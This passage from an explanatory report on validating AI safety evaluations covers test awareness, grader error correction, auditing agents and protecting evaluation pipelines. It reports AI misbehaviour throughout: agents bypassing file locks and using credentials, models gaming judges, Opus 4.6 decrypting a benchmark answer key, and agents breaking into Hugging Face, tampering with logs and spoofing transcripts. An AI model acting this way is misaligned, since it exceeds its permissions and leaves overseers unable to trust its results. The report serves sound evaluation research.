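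None of the tested models wrote outright that it was in a test. Five of the 900 audits contained an uncertain remark about being in a test, compared with one of 100 untouched sessions. These counts cover only awareness expressed in the models' output, and the realism judge may miss clues that a tested model detects. For example, a Claude model wrote the first part of every session, but none of the tested models was a Claude model. Lim and Neo didn't measure whether the tested models detected the change of author.

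The audits did find misbehaviour. When a file was locked, the models bypassed the lock in 87–94% of runs. Some may have mistaken the lock for a fault, so Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against changing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then never bypassed the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 runs. The models used a colleague's credentials in only 1–6% of runs, although in some runs they never came across the credentials, so could not have used them.

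These rates apply to situations that the auditor arranged. To estimate how often users would encounter a bypassed lock, a developer would also need to know how often agents run into locked files.

### Comparison with real use

The ED compares a model's behaviour on the same tasks in a test and in ordinary use. Records of real use are a poor source for the second half of that comparison because users rarely ask for what a test asks for, so a model may misbehave less simply because it has fewer opportunities. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore recommend replaying the test's own tasks in settings modelled on ordinary use, with the same version of the model. People who don't know which setting is which try to tell them apart, and the evaluator removes suspected cues one at a time to see which change the model's behaviour. A model might still distinguish settings that people can't. Ordinary use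 also varies, so the evaluator should simulate several plausible versions of it.

If the replay is convincing, an evaluator can compare its rate directly with the limit without calculating the ED. The ED is more useful for judging how far to trust similar tests that nobody has replayed. In the example with a test rate of 5% and a limit of 10%, an evaluator who found equal rates in both settings would need roughly 150 independent cases in each to rule out a gap of 5 points.

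Real traffic is more useful for measuring common behaviours than rare ones. By the zero-miss formula, an evaluator would need about 30,000 independent conversations without an incident to put the rate below 1 in 10,000, and the monitor would have to catch every incident. An opportunity to sabotage a safety test may rarely arise in ordinary conversations. Traffic also contains tests, since users try jailbreaks and researchers run experiments. A model that suspected a test everywhere would have an ED near zero, but it could stop behaving well if it later became confident that a situation was real.

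### When no deployment-like version exists

Some tasks exist only as tests, such as a competition benchmark or a scenario designed to tempt a model into sabotage. Others could have a realistic version, but the evaluator lacks the access or money to build it. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the ED undetermined in both cases and ask the evaluator to state which applies. They leave the ED for SWE-bench Verified undetermined because Anthropic measured recognition there without measuring the same behaviour in a matched realistic setting.

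Even if a model may have recognised the test, an evaluator can still claim that it can carry out the attack, because one success under the stated conditions is enough. To claim that the rate in ordinary use is no higher than the test rate, the evaluator needs independent evidence that the test brings out the behaviour more strongly than ordinary use does. Without such evidence, the evaluator should report the rate for the test alone: "The model attempted sabotage in 5% of runs of this simulated scenario. We have no realistic version of the scenario and make no claim about the rate in ordinary use."

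## Validating graders and auditing agents

A reported sabotage rate of 5% is the share of runs that a grader flagged as sabotage. If the grader misses half the sabotage and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 10%. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, there may be no sabotage. The grader is often a language model, sometimes one closely related to the system under test, so the two may make the same mistakes.

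### Comparing a grader with human labels

The basic check is to have people label a sample of outputs and count how often the grader disagrees with them. The sample should come from the system under test, because a grader that recognises crude sabotage in a public benchmark may miss subtler sabotage by a newer model. It must include outputs the grader didn't flag, since all the grader's misses are among them. If the behaviour the grader looks for is rare, people can label a larger share of the flagged outputs, as long as they weight each labelled output by the number of outputs it represents.

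People who label data to validate a grader shouldn't see its verdicts. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without help from AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With help, their average attack success rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but they often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change. Labels produced that way would partly copy the grader's verdicts, so its measured accuracy would be too high.

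*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a blind check of a similar tool. The paper reviews 114 studies of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are supposed to become better at improving themselves. A language model recorded 30 facts about each study, such as whether its final test was separate from the tests used during development. A person then recorded the same facts for 30 randomly chosen studies without seeing the model's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 answers. A third reader, who didn't know which answers came from the model, sided with the person 174 times.

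The model agreed with the final codes 81% of the time. This figure may be too high, because the third reader didn't re-examine the 723 codes on which the model and the person had agreed, and both could have been wrong.

Validators should estimate a grader's error rates separately for each system under test. Suppose model A sabotages 10% of runs and model B 15%, and the grader catches 80% of A's sabotage but only 40% of B's. With no false alarms, it flags 8% of A's runs and 6% of B's, so B looks safer even though it sabotages more often. Correcting both flag rates with the average sensitivity of 60% would still rank the models in the wrong order.

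The check also has to be repeated whenever the system, the grader model or the grader's instructions change. Chen and colleagues recommend that developers report how well a grader agrees with a trusted reference on outputs produced after optimisation, because training can change the kinds of mistakes the grader has to catch.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Once a validator knows a grader's error rates, they can correct the rate it reports. Let π be the true rate of the behaviour, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The flagged outputs consist of real cases that the grader catches and false alarms, so

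flagged rate = π × s + (1 − π) × (1 − c)

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it for disease screening in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 12% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.65, or 10.8%, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. But if the sensitivity was measured on another system and is really 0.40 on this one, the true rate is 0.07/0.35, or 20%. The corrected estimate would then be about half the true rate, and no one could detect the error from the flagged rate alone.

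The error rates are themselves estimates, which makes the corrected rate less certain. If p is the flagged rate among n outputs, and people have checked the grader on n₁ outputs with the behaviour and n₀ without it, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + π²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − π)²c(1 − c)/n₀] / (s + c − 1)²

Suppose the 12% comes from 2,000 outputs, and the error rates are estimated from 100 outputs with the behaviour and 200 without. Treating the error rates as exact gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 13%. Including their uncertainty widens it to about 6% to 16%. Most of the added width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because most outputs lack the behaviour and a small error in the specificity affects all of them.

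The correction can also give impossible answers. If the same grader flagged only 4% of outputs, the formula would give −1.5%, so either the behaviour is too rare for this grader to measure or the specificity is wrong. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader flags outputs with and without the behaviour at the same rate, and no correction is possible. The formula also can't identify which individual outputs the grader got wrong.

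### When training changes the error rates

A model trained on its own judgements went from approving 72% of its answers to approving 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at 20%. Chen and colleagues cite this result from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), in which Zhou trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on school maths problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct one. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected, and used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

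Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejected 34.9% of wrong ones (its specificity). With the pass rate before training, 0.716, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an accuracy of (0.716 + 0.349 − 1)/(0.964 + 0.349 − 1), or 21%, which matches the answer key. With the same error rates and the pass rate after training, 0.938, it gives 92%, but the true accuracy was still 20%. The old error rates no longer applied because the trained model wrote wrong answers that the judge was more likely to accept.

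Zhou also ran a control that rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead of for winning the judge's approval. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy barely changed in that run, which is good evidence that training on the judge's verdicts had inflated the pass rate.

The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, to keep its accuracy low. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate model limits it more. When the model could reason, its accuracy started at about 84% and the gap was only 8.6 percentage points. In a repetition with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in three of five training runs and didn't rise in the other two. Training against a judge doesn't always inflate its scores, but a validator can't assume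 that a grader stays as accurate once a model has been trained against it.

### Errors that graders share

A second grader seems like an obvious remedy, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes. If two tools each miss 30% of cases and their misses are independent, they both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss the same cases, they both miss 30%, and the second tool catches nothing that the first one missed. For a correlation φ between the misses of two tools that each miss a share m, the share that both miss is

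m² + φ × m(1 − m)

Zhou compared pairs of judges from different model families and found correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 in which wrong answers they accepted. With a correlation of 0.33, two tools that each miss 30% of errors would both miss about 16% of them.

The table shows the share of the Qwen model's wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after one of Zhou's training runs. Only the model's own judge had any part in the training.

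| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Even a panel that required all three families to agree passed more than half of the wrong answers. Correlated errors at the end of training explain only part of this. The three judges all accepted 581 of the same wrong answers, while independent errors at the same individual rates would have produced about 497. Training against one judge also made the others worse, which was the bigger problem. The Qwen judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points, compared with 9 for Llama and 15 for Gemma, which had less room to rise. Judges from other families were somewhat less affected in this run, but not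 enough to make the panel reliable.

Shared errors can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Chen and colleagues use λ for the extent to which the grader in the final test shares the bias of the judge used during development. In their model,

measured gain − true gain = λ × increase in the development judge's bias

If development inflates the judge's scores by 20 points, and half of that inflation carries over to the final test (λ = 0.5), the final test overstates the gain by 10 points. Moving to new test questions doesn't remove this error, because the bias is in the grading. The formula assumes that errors add up, and estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's.

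Changing how the grader works helped much more than adding graders. When Zhou told the Qwen judge to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a set of 128 problems. When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the answer it was grading, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could solve most of these problems itself, but seeing an answer apparently swayed it. If a grader really works out its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its rate of wrongly accepted answers can't exceed its own error rate on those problems.

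Having a grader write its own solution first only helps if the grader can do the task. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 attempts at programming problems. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, its overestimate of the pass rate fell from 37.8 to 22.7 percentage points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the overestimate rose from 58.8 to 63.7 points. A grader that makes the same error about a medicine as the system it grades would still approve the wrong answer, because it would write that answer itself. For behaviour without a single right answer, Zhou suggests that a grader could commit to its criteria beforehand, but has not tested this.

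### Choosing a grader from another family

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. Chen and colleagues cite research in which it persisted even when graders used objective criteria. A grader may recognise its own style or respond to a label that names the author. Evaluators can test for the label's effect by removing or swapping labels. A grader may also approve a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake, regardless of who appears to have written it. To detect this, a validator needs to compare the grader's error rates on its own family's outputs and on others, using human judgements as the reference.

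A grader from a different model family isn't necessarily better. In Zhou's maths experiment, Gemma accepted more of the Qwen model's wrong answers than the Qwen model did. On programming problems, a small Qwen model accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs, Gemma accepted 60.0%, and a larger Qwen model accepted only 25.7%. The best grader of the three was a more capable model from the same family, so graders should be chosen by their measured error rates as well as their family.

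*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) assigned graders so that no model decided on its own runs. The benchmark gives seven coding agents 199 tasks and lets each agent write some of the tests for its own code. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, looked for signs of cheating, such as tests that would pass whatever the code did. Two of the agents also ran on these models, so GPT-5.5 alone decided on the runs by Claude Opus 4.7, and vice versa. For the other five agents, both judges had to agree, and disagreements were left for review.

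The rule stops a model from judging its own runs, but it makes the agents harder to compare. GPT-5.5 was the only judge for Claude Opus 4.7, and it found that 13.1% of the runs included tests that didn't use the feature the task asked for. The figure for the older Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.4%, but both judges had to agree, and 61 of its 199 runs were excluded because the judges disagreed. The newer model may have written worse tests, or GPT-5.5 may flag this problem more often than Claude does. The rule also covers only identical models, so Claude Opus 4.7 still helped to judge Claude Opus 4.6.

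Yan and Kjolstad checked for self-preference by comparing how often the two judges agreed, which was 95.5% of the time on GPT-5.5's runs and 79.1% on the other agents' runs. Raw agreement is not very informative here, because almost all of GPT-5.5's runs looked clean and two judges who rarely flag anything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was lower on GPT-5.5's runs (0.17) than on the rest (0.36). Self-preference could cause this, since a judge that was lenient towards its own runs would disagree with the other judge more often. But the 95% interval for kappa on GPT-5.5's runs, −0.02 to 0.49, is too wide to tell, and measures of agreement don't show which judge is right.

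A better rule for comparisons is to grade every system with the same model, from a family that none of the systems belongs to. If no such model is good enough at the task, the validator can use graders from two families on every output and correct each grader's scores with error rates measured separately for each system.

### Auditing agents depend on what they are given

An auditing agent is harder to validate than a grader because it also creates the evidence. The agent can fail to bring out a behaviour, and the grader can fail to recognise one that the agent did bring out. If the agent brings out sabotage in half of the audits of a sabotaging model, and the grader recognises 80% of those cases, the combined sensitivity is 40%. Human labels on the transcripts can measure the grader's 80%, but not what a better agent would have found. To measure what the agent missed, a validator needs models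 with known behaviours. Even then, the result depends on the agent's skill, and AuditBench found that its agent made poor use of good tools.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how far an auditing agent's results depend on the background material it receives. They used Petri to audit two models, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in simulated programming work, with either GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5 as the auditor. The auditors looked for three behaviours: following harmful instructions, sycophancy, and reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible task. Some auditors received no extra material. Others could browse a real codebase, which earlier work had found makes tests more realistic, or transcripts of the tested model on a related benchmark. The researchers ran 20 audits for each combination, and three other language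 models scored the behaviour from 1 to 10.

The material had a large effect on reward hacking scores. With Grok as the auditor, the codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one tested model and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the same two models scored close to the minimum with or without the codebase. Transcripts raised the scores for all four pairs of auditor and tested model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The material had no consistent effect on scores for the other two behaviours.

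The transcripts probably taught the auditors what kind of task provokes reward hacking, rather than the tested model's weaknesses. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditors only the summary of the benchmark, with no transcripts, the summary alone reproduced most of the increase. The increase disappeared when the researchers described the behaviour differently, whereas the codebase's effect recurred in three of four pairs with a different scenario and set of materials.

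These results don't show which configuration is right. An auditor that provokes more reward hacking is better at finding out whether a model will ever hack, but its score may be a worse measure of how often the model does so in ordinary work. The exact scores are uncertain because each combination had 20 audits and the three judges agreed only moderately. Still, the differences are large enough that a developer could make a model look much better or worse on reward hacking by changing the auditor or its reading material.

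A failed audit can also look like a clean result. In one sycophancy audit, the auditor wrote its commands as ordinary text, so no test took place, but the run still received the lowest possible sycophancy score. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor for harmful compliance, its provider's safeguards blocked the requests unless it had the codebase. Slater and colleagues excluded those comparisons, which an automated pipeline might have counted as good behaviour.

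Validators should fix the auditor model, its instructions, its materials and its number of turns before measuring error rates, and treat failed runs as missing data. They should test this configuration on models with and without known behaviours, then repeat some of the audits with other reasonable configurations to see how much the results change. The four practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted similar evidence from agent-assisted audits, including what the audit had covered and whether they could reproduce a successful attack after a fix. They also thought the auditing agents themselves needed evaluation.

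### When one family does most of the auditing

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, is an example of a developer relying heavily on its own models. In 2,600 sessions, an investigator model probed Opus 4.8 in simulated scenarios and a judge model scored its behaviour. The investigators were Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and a version of Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's training and rated the summaries for concerning behaviour. Mythos Preview then reviewed a draft of the assessment.

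Agreement among these models may show only that they share the same family's assumptions. If Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both learned to treat some kind of shortcut as normal, the summaries could leave it out. Anthropic reports that in roughly one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 reasoned about what a grader would accept instead of what the task required. That would be several hundred episodes in the sample, few enough for people to read and remove false alarms, but reading them wouldn't reveal any episodes that Opus 4.7 failed to flag.

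Anthropic tested whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's. This test can detect favouritism towards a name, but it doesn't check for mistakes that two related models would both make about unlabelled work.

The assessment wasn't entirely automated, which weakens the criticism. Researchers read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, and the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs ran their own tests. Mythos Preview's review also noted that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable, so a related model can clearly find some faults. The criticism is a reason to doubt how much the agreement proves, but it isn't evidence that the models missed anything in particular. If people labeled a random sample of the 2,600 sessions without seeing the judge's scores, including sessions the judge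 scored as harmless, their labels would show how often the judge was wrong about what happened.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

Human labels are expensive, and for some behaviours nobody can supply them. In 1980, the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a way to estimate the error rates of two medical tests without knowing who was ill. Applying it to graders requires two of them to assess every case in two populations with different rates of the behaviour.

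There are six unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each grader (s_A, c_A, s_B and c_B) and the true rate in each population. In a population with true rate π, the expected shares are

both flag = π s_A s_B + (1 − π)(1 − c_A)(1 − c_B)

only A flags = π s_A(1 − s_B) + (1 − π)(1 − c_A)c_B

only B flags = π(1 − s_A)s_B + (1 − π)c_A(1 − c_B)

The four shares add up to 1, so the share that neither flags follows from the other three. Each population therefore gives three equations. Two populations give six equations for the six unknowns, while a single population would give only three equations for five unknowns.

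The method makes three main assumptions:

- Among cases with the behaviour, A's misses are unrelated to B's, and among cases without it, their false alarms are unrelated.
- Each grader has the same error rates in both populations.
- The two populations have different true rates, since otherwise the second would only repeat the equations of the first.

The equations also have a solution in which the labels "has the behaviour" and "lacks the behaviour" are swapped. Assuming that the graders do better than chance rules out this solution.

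An example shows why graders' misses must be independent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain sabotage, and each grader misses 30 of those 100 and raises no false alarms.

| | Independent misses | Same misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 49 | 70 |
| Only A flags | 21 | 0 |
| Only B flags | 21 | 0 |
| Neither flags | 909 | 930 |
| Estimated sensitivity of each grader | 70% | 100% |
| Estimated number of sabotaged runs | 100 | 70 |

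If the misses are independent, A catches 49 of the 70 runs that B flags, so its sensitivity is correctly estimated at 70%. If both graders miss the same runs, A catches all 70 of the runs that B flags, and the estimated sensitivity of both graders is 100%. The 30 runs that they both miss look the same as honest runs. Testing a second population with 400 sabotaged runs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the graders would again agree on every run, and the estimate would be 280 sabotaged runs instead of 400. With a moderate correlation of 0.33 between the misses, the estimates for the original population would be 80% sensitivity and about 88 sabotaged runs.

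A validator also can't check the assumptions with the same data, because six equations are just enough to determine six unknowns. Adding a third grader would give 14 equations for eight unknowns, and the validator could use the extra equations to detect some kinds of shared error. But if all three graders miss the same dishonest runs, those runs will still look honest.

Language-model graders are likely to violate these assumptions. Zhou's judges from three families made related mistakes, and their error rates varied with the model they judged, so the outputs of two different models aren't suitable as the two populations. A validator could instead use two kinds of task for one model, though the sabotage might be harder to recognise in one of them. The method is more credible when the tools work differently, for example when one is a program that checks whether files changed and the other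 is a language model that reads the transcript.

### What a small set of verified cases adds

A small number of cases with known answers can reveal shared errors that no amount of unlabelled data would expose. Suppose a validator has 60 runs known to contain sabotage, and two graders that each miss 30% of sabotage. About 5 of the 60 runs should get past both graders if their misses are independent, and 18 if they miss the same runs. The 95% intervals for the joint miss rate would be about 4% to 18% in the first case and 20% to 43% in the second. These do not overlap, so 60 runs are enough to tell the two extremes apart.

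Labelling random runs that neither grader flagged is much less efficient. In the example with 1,000 runs, 30 of the 930 unflagged runs contain sabotage if the graders miss the same runs, compared with 9 of 909 if their misses are independent. A sample of 100 would contain about three sabotaged runs in the first case and one in the second, a difference too small to rely on. A random sample is still useful because it represents the system's real outputs and may reveal a kind of sabotage that nobody thought to include among the known cases.

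The known cases shouldn't come only from runs that the graders flagged, because the graders would then appear to miss nothing. Better sources are random human review, planted behaviours, and programs that check what actually happened. Human labels are not always enough, since people can miss the same subtle cases that a grader misses. Zhou cites an earlier study in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating them.

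Even a small random sample can change a conclusion. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Based mostly on the language model's codes, 60% of the studies had a final test that was fully separate from development, and 30% claimed a broader scope than they had tested. Among those in the human-coded sample, the figures were 45% and 55%. That sample is too small for precise estimates, and the researchers don't use it to correct individual codes, but both differences suggest that the language model coded the papers too favorably.

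## Keeping the system away from the tool's code and test material

A validator who measures a grader's error rates carefully can still publish a wrong result if the program that counts the grader's verdicts has been altered. The model under test may have written part of that program. Anthropic disclosed in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model extensively, through its programming tool Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

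Anthropic doesn't consider the risk significant because it believes that models trained with its current practices are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It says it is monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but doesn't describe them.

The second reason is partly circular, because some of the tests that found no such goals may have run on software that the model had helped to repair. The disclosure doesn't specify which tests. The blogger thezvi raises a similar problem in *Claude Opus 4.6*, asking how anyone can trust the evaluation if the transcripts are always judged by Claude models. Outside tests don't depend on Anthropic's code, but the UK AI Security Institute had only three working days with an early version of the model.

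The first reason is less circular, but it covers only deliberate sabotage. A model with no hidden goals might still make a failing test pass by loosening the test's criteria, and an engineer in a hurry might accept the change. Anthropic itself warns that teams may accept code they don't fully understand.

Debugging can bias results even when every fix is correct. Suppose an evaluation has ten bugs, five that make the model look worse and five that make it look better. If the team looks for bugs mainly when a score is surprisingly bad, it might fix four of the bugs that make the model look worse and only one that makes it look better. Four of the five remaining bugs would then favour the model.

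The practical risk with Opus 4.6 was probably small. The model had already passed most of the relevant benchmark thresholds, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees when it decided, for example, that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. This is a reason to worry less about this model, but it isn't evidence that the code was correct.

The contents lists of the later system cards for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) have no section on this practice, though that doesn't show that it stopped. Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use of Mythos Preview, to reduce the chance that the model would damage internal infrastructure. A review at that point makes sense, but it can't check code that the model writes afterwards. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable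 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This somewhat weakens its first reason for accepting the risk in February.

### Two cases of access

Opus 4.6 also reached test material while taking a test, when it found the answer key to the BrowseComp benchmark. The answers were encrypted, but the model went looking for them and decrypted them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, it obtained all 1,266 answers, although it needed only one.

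Leaked benchmark material had little effect on Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score. pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* summarises Anthropic's findings for a version of the test in which several agents worked together. On 11 problems, the model got answers from benchmark material. In two runs it had identified the test, while most of the other leaks came from sources such as papers and blog posts. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved eight, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have given about 85.9%.

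The count of leaks can also be wrong. Anthropic's original detection software missed three cases in Opus 4.6's best single-agent results, and Anthropic later found nine missed cases for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated from one another. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scorer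 accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

The agents seem mainly to have been trying to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Protecting the answer key better wouldn't remove the incentive to do this, because a system that pursues a high score can benefit from knowing how it is calculated. A validator therefore needs to protect the scorer and the logs as well as the answers.

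According to the same account, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A grader could judge a spoofed transcript perfectly and still be wrong about what the agent did. The shared cheat also undermines the statistics. Runs in 1,200 separate sandboxes would normally count as 1,200 independent measurements, but not if the agents exchange methods.

The investigators used AI themselves. In a thread archived by The Code, one of them wrote that they had no strong reason to believe the AIs helping them would try to sabotage the investigation. Like Anthropic, they relied partly on a judgement about the models' intentions.

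### How selection wears out a tool

Flawed models can also become more likely to pass a tool without access to its code. If developers use the tool to choose or train models, they favour models that pass it, including those with flaws it misses.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidate models have a hidden flaw. Tool A detects 80% of the flawed models, or 160, never raises a false alarm, and misses the same 40 every time. The developer can discard the flagged models or retrain them until they pass, but retraining may hide a flaw from tool A without removing it. Tool B also detects 80% of flawed models, but the developer has kept it out of training and selection, and its misses are unrelated to A's.

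| What happens to the 160 flagged models | Models that pass A | Of these, flawed | Share flawed | Found by A | Found by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 840 | 40 | 4.8% | 0 | 32 |
| Retrained, all flaws removed | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | 0 | 32 |
| Retrained, half the flaws only hidden | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% | 0 | 96 |
| Retrained, all flaws only hidden | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 0 | 160 |

Tool A gives the same result in every row. Someone who knew only its original 80% sensitivity would put the chance that a passing model is flawed at 4.8%, but the true figure could be as high as 20%. If π is the original share of flawed models, s is the tool's sensitivity and h is the share of retrained models whose flaw is only hidden, the share still flawed after retraining is

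π × (1 − s + s × h)

Zhou's maths experiment is a real example, since training against a judge raised its approval rate but not the model's accuracy.

The example supports keeping at least one tool out of training. But a held-out tool also becomes less reliable when the developer retrains the models it flags. If B flags the 96 models in the third row, and the developer retrains them with the same mixed success, 48 of the flaws remain but B no longer detects them. With the 24 that B originally missed, that makes 72 flawed models that pass both tools. Tests in which an investigator searches for new failures should lose reliability more slowly than a fixed set of questions, but training until the investigator finds nothing has a similar effect.

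A developer who holds a tool back gives up information that could improve the model. A reasonable compromise is to use most tools freely, record how often each one's findings have influenced training, and save at least one for the final decision. If that tool finds a problem, the developer should look for the cause, such as faulty training data, instead of training the model until the warning disappears.

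To be cautious when assessing dangerous abilities, developers can test several snapshots of a model and count the highest score. Anthropic did this with snapshots of Opus 4.6 from different points in training, so choosing a weaker snapshot for release couldn't lower the assessment.

### A benchmark built by a model it tests

A system under test can both write and select the test material, as *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows. This benchmark measures how much agents improve at business tasks after practising on related ones. People collected some existing benchmarks as a starting point, then left the rest of the construction to OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5, which designed the scenarios, built the tasks and reviewed the results. The same agent is one of the four that the benchmark tests.

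The researchers run each attempt in its own container, where the agent can't read the reference answers, the evaluator's files or other attempts. This addresses the BrowseComp problem, but not GPT-5.5's influence on which tasks exist.

The pipeline kept a group of tasks only if the calibration agent, also running GPT-5.5, scored roughly 40–60% without practice, improved by about 10 to 30 percentage points after practice, and stayed below 80%. GPT-5.5's published results, 49.4% without practice and a 15.1-point improvement with the best kind of practice, therefore largely reflect how the tasks were selected.

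The results for other agents are more informative, because the pipeline didn't select tasks based on their scores. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 16.4 points and a DeepSeek model gained 5.2. Even these gains may overstate the benefit of practice on business tasks in general, because the pipeline excluded tasks on which practice didn't help GPT-5.5. The scores without practice also can't rule out an advantage for the builder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored almost the same, but the pipeline would have rejected or revised any group of tasks that was too easy for GPT-5.5.

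### Checking the pipeline

A validator first needs a record of who or what wrote each component, including the tasks, answer key, scoring code, grader instructions, and logging and analysis scripts. The record should name any model that helped and the person who reviewed its work. It should be drawn from version control and access logs, not from the model's own account. The validator can then focus on components that the system under test helped write and whose errors could change a decision.

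Next, the validator freezes the versions before the official run. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, will reveal any later change. If someone finds a bug after seeing the results, the team should fix it in a new version and rescore every model in the comparison, so that it can't correct only the scores it dislikes.

Seeded faults test whether the pipeline reports problems that the validator knows are there. The validator can insert runs with known misbehaviour as early in the process as possible and check that they appear in the final report. By the zero-miss formula, catching 59 of 59 independent cases puts the miss rate below 5% for faults of that kind. The validator can also leave a decoy answer key where no legitimate run would look. An agent that gives the decoy's distinctive wrong answers has almost certainly reached material it shouldn't have.

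The other kind of seeded fault is a bug planted in a copy of the code. Suppose a validator plants 40 bugs, and reviewers find 30 of them along with 12 real ones. If the real bugs are as easy to find as the planted ones, the reviewers have found about three quarters of the real bugs, so there are about 16 in total and about four have not been found. This estimate will be too low if a model has hidden a bug on purpose.

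Experience with accidental faults suggests that language models can help with this kind of review. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), Tu, Wang and colleagues had models look for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software environment. They found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that its authors confirmed, even though nine subject experts had helped validate the benchmark. In one task, the instructions specified a standard chemical notation for drugs, but the scoring script checked for drug names.

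Those 12 faults can't show how often the method misses faults, because the method itself found them. For another benchmark, BIXBench, independent experts had corrected 17 of 50 tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided those corrections into 24 faults. Five models together identified 20 of the 24, or 83%, with a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 93% if the faults are independent. Checking 50 tasks cost less than $15, so this seems worth doing, preferably with models unrelated to the one that wrote the code.

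The validator should also repeat a sample of the work on separate infrastructure. Rescoring saved outputs tests the scoring code. With a fixed scoring program, the same output should always get the same score, so any difference needs an explanation. If 2% of scores are wrong, a random sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong score. Rescoring can't detect a spoofed transcript, so the validator also needs new runs on machines the system didn't help set up, with logs it can't alter. New runs vary by chance, so they need larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misbehaviour rates of 5% and 10%, the validator would need over 400 runs on each set of infrastructure.

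Finally, people should rebuild the most critical parts without the system's help. They might write a new scorer from the specification, without looking at the old code, and run both scorers on the same outputs. Any disagreement would mean that one version has a fault or the specification is ambiguous. Rebuilding everything would take a lot of work, but the part that compares answers with a key or writes the log is often small.

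### Lessons from avionics and compilers

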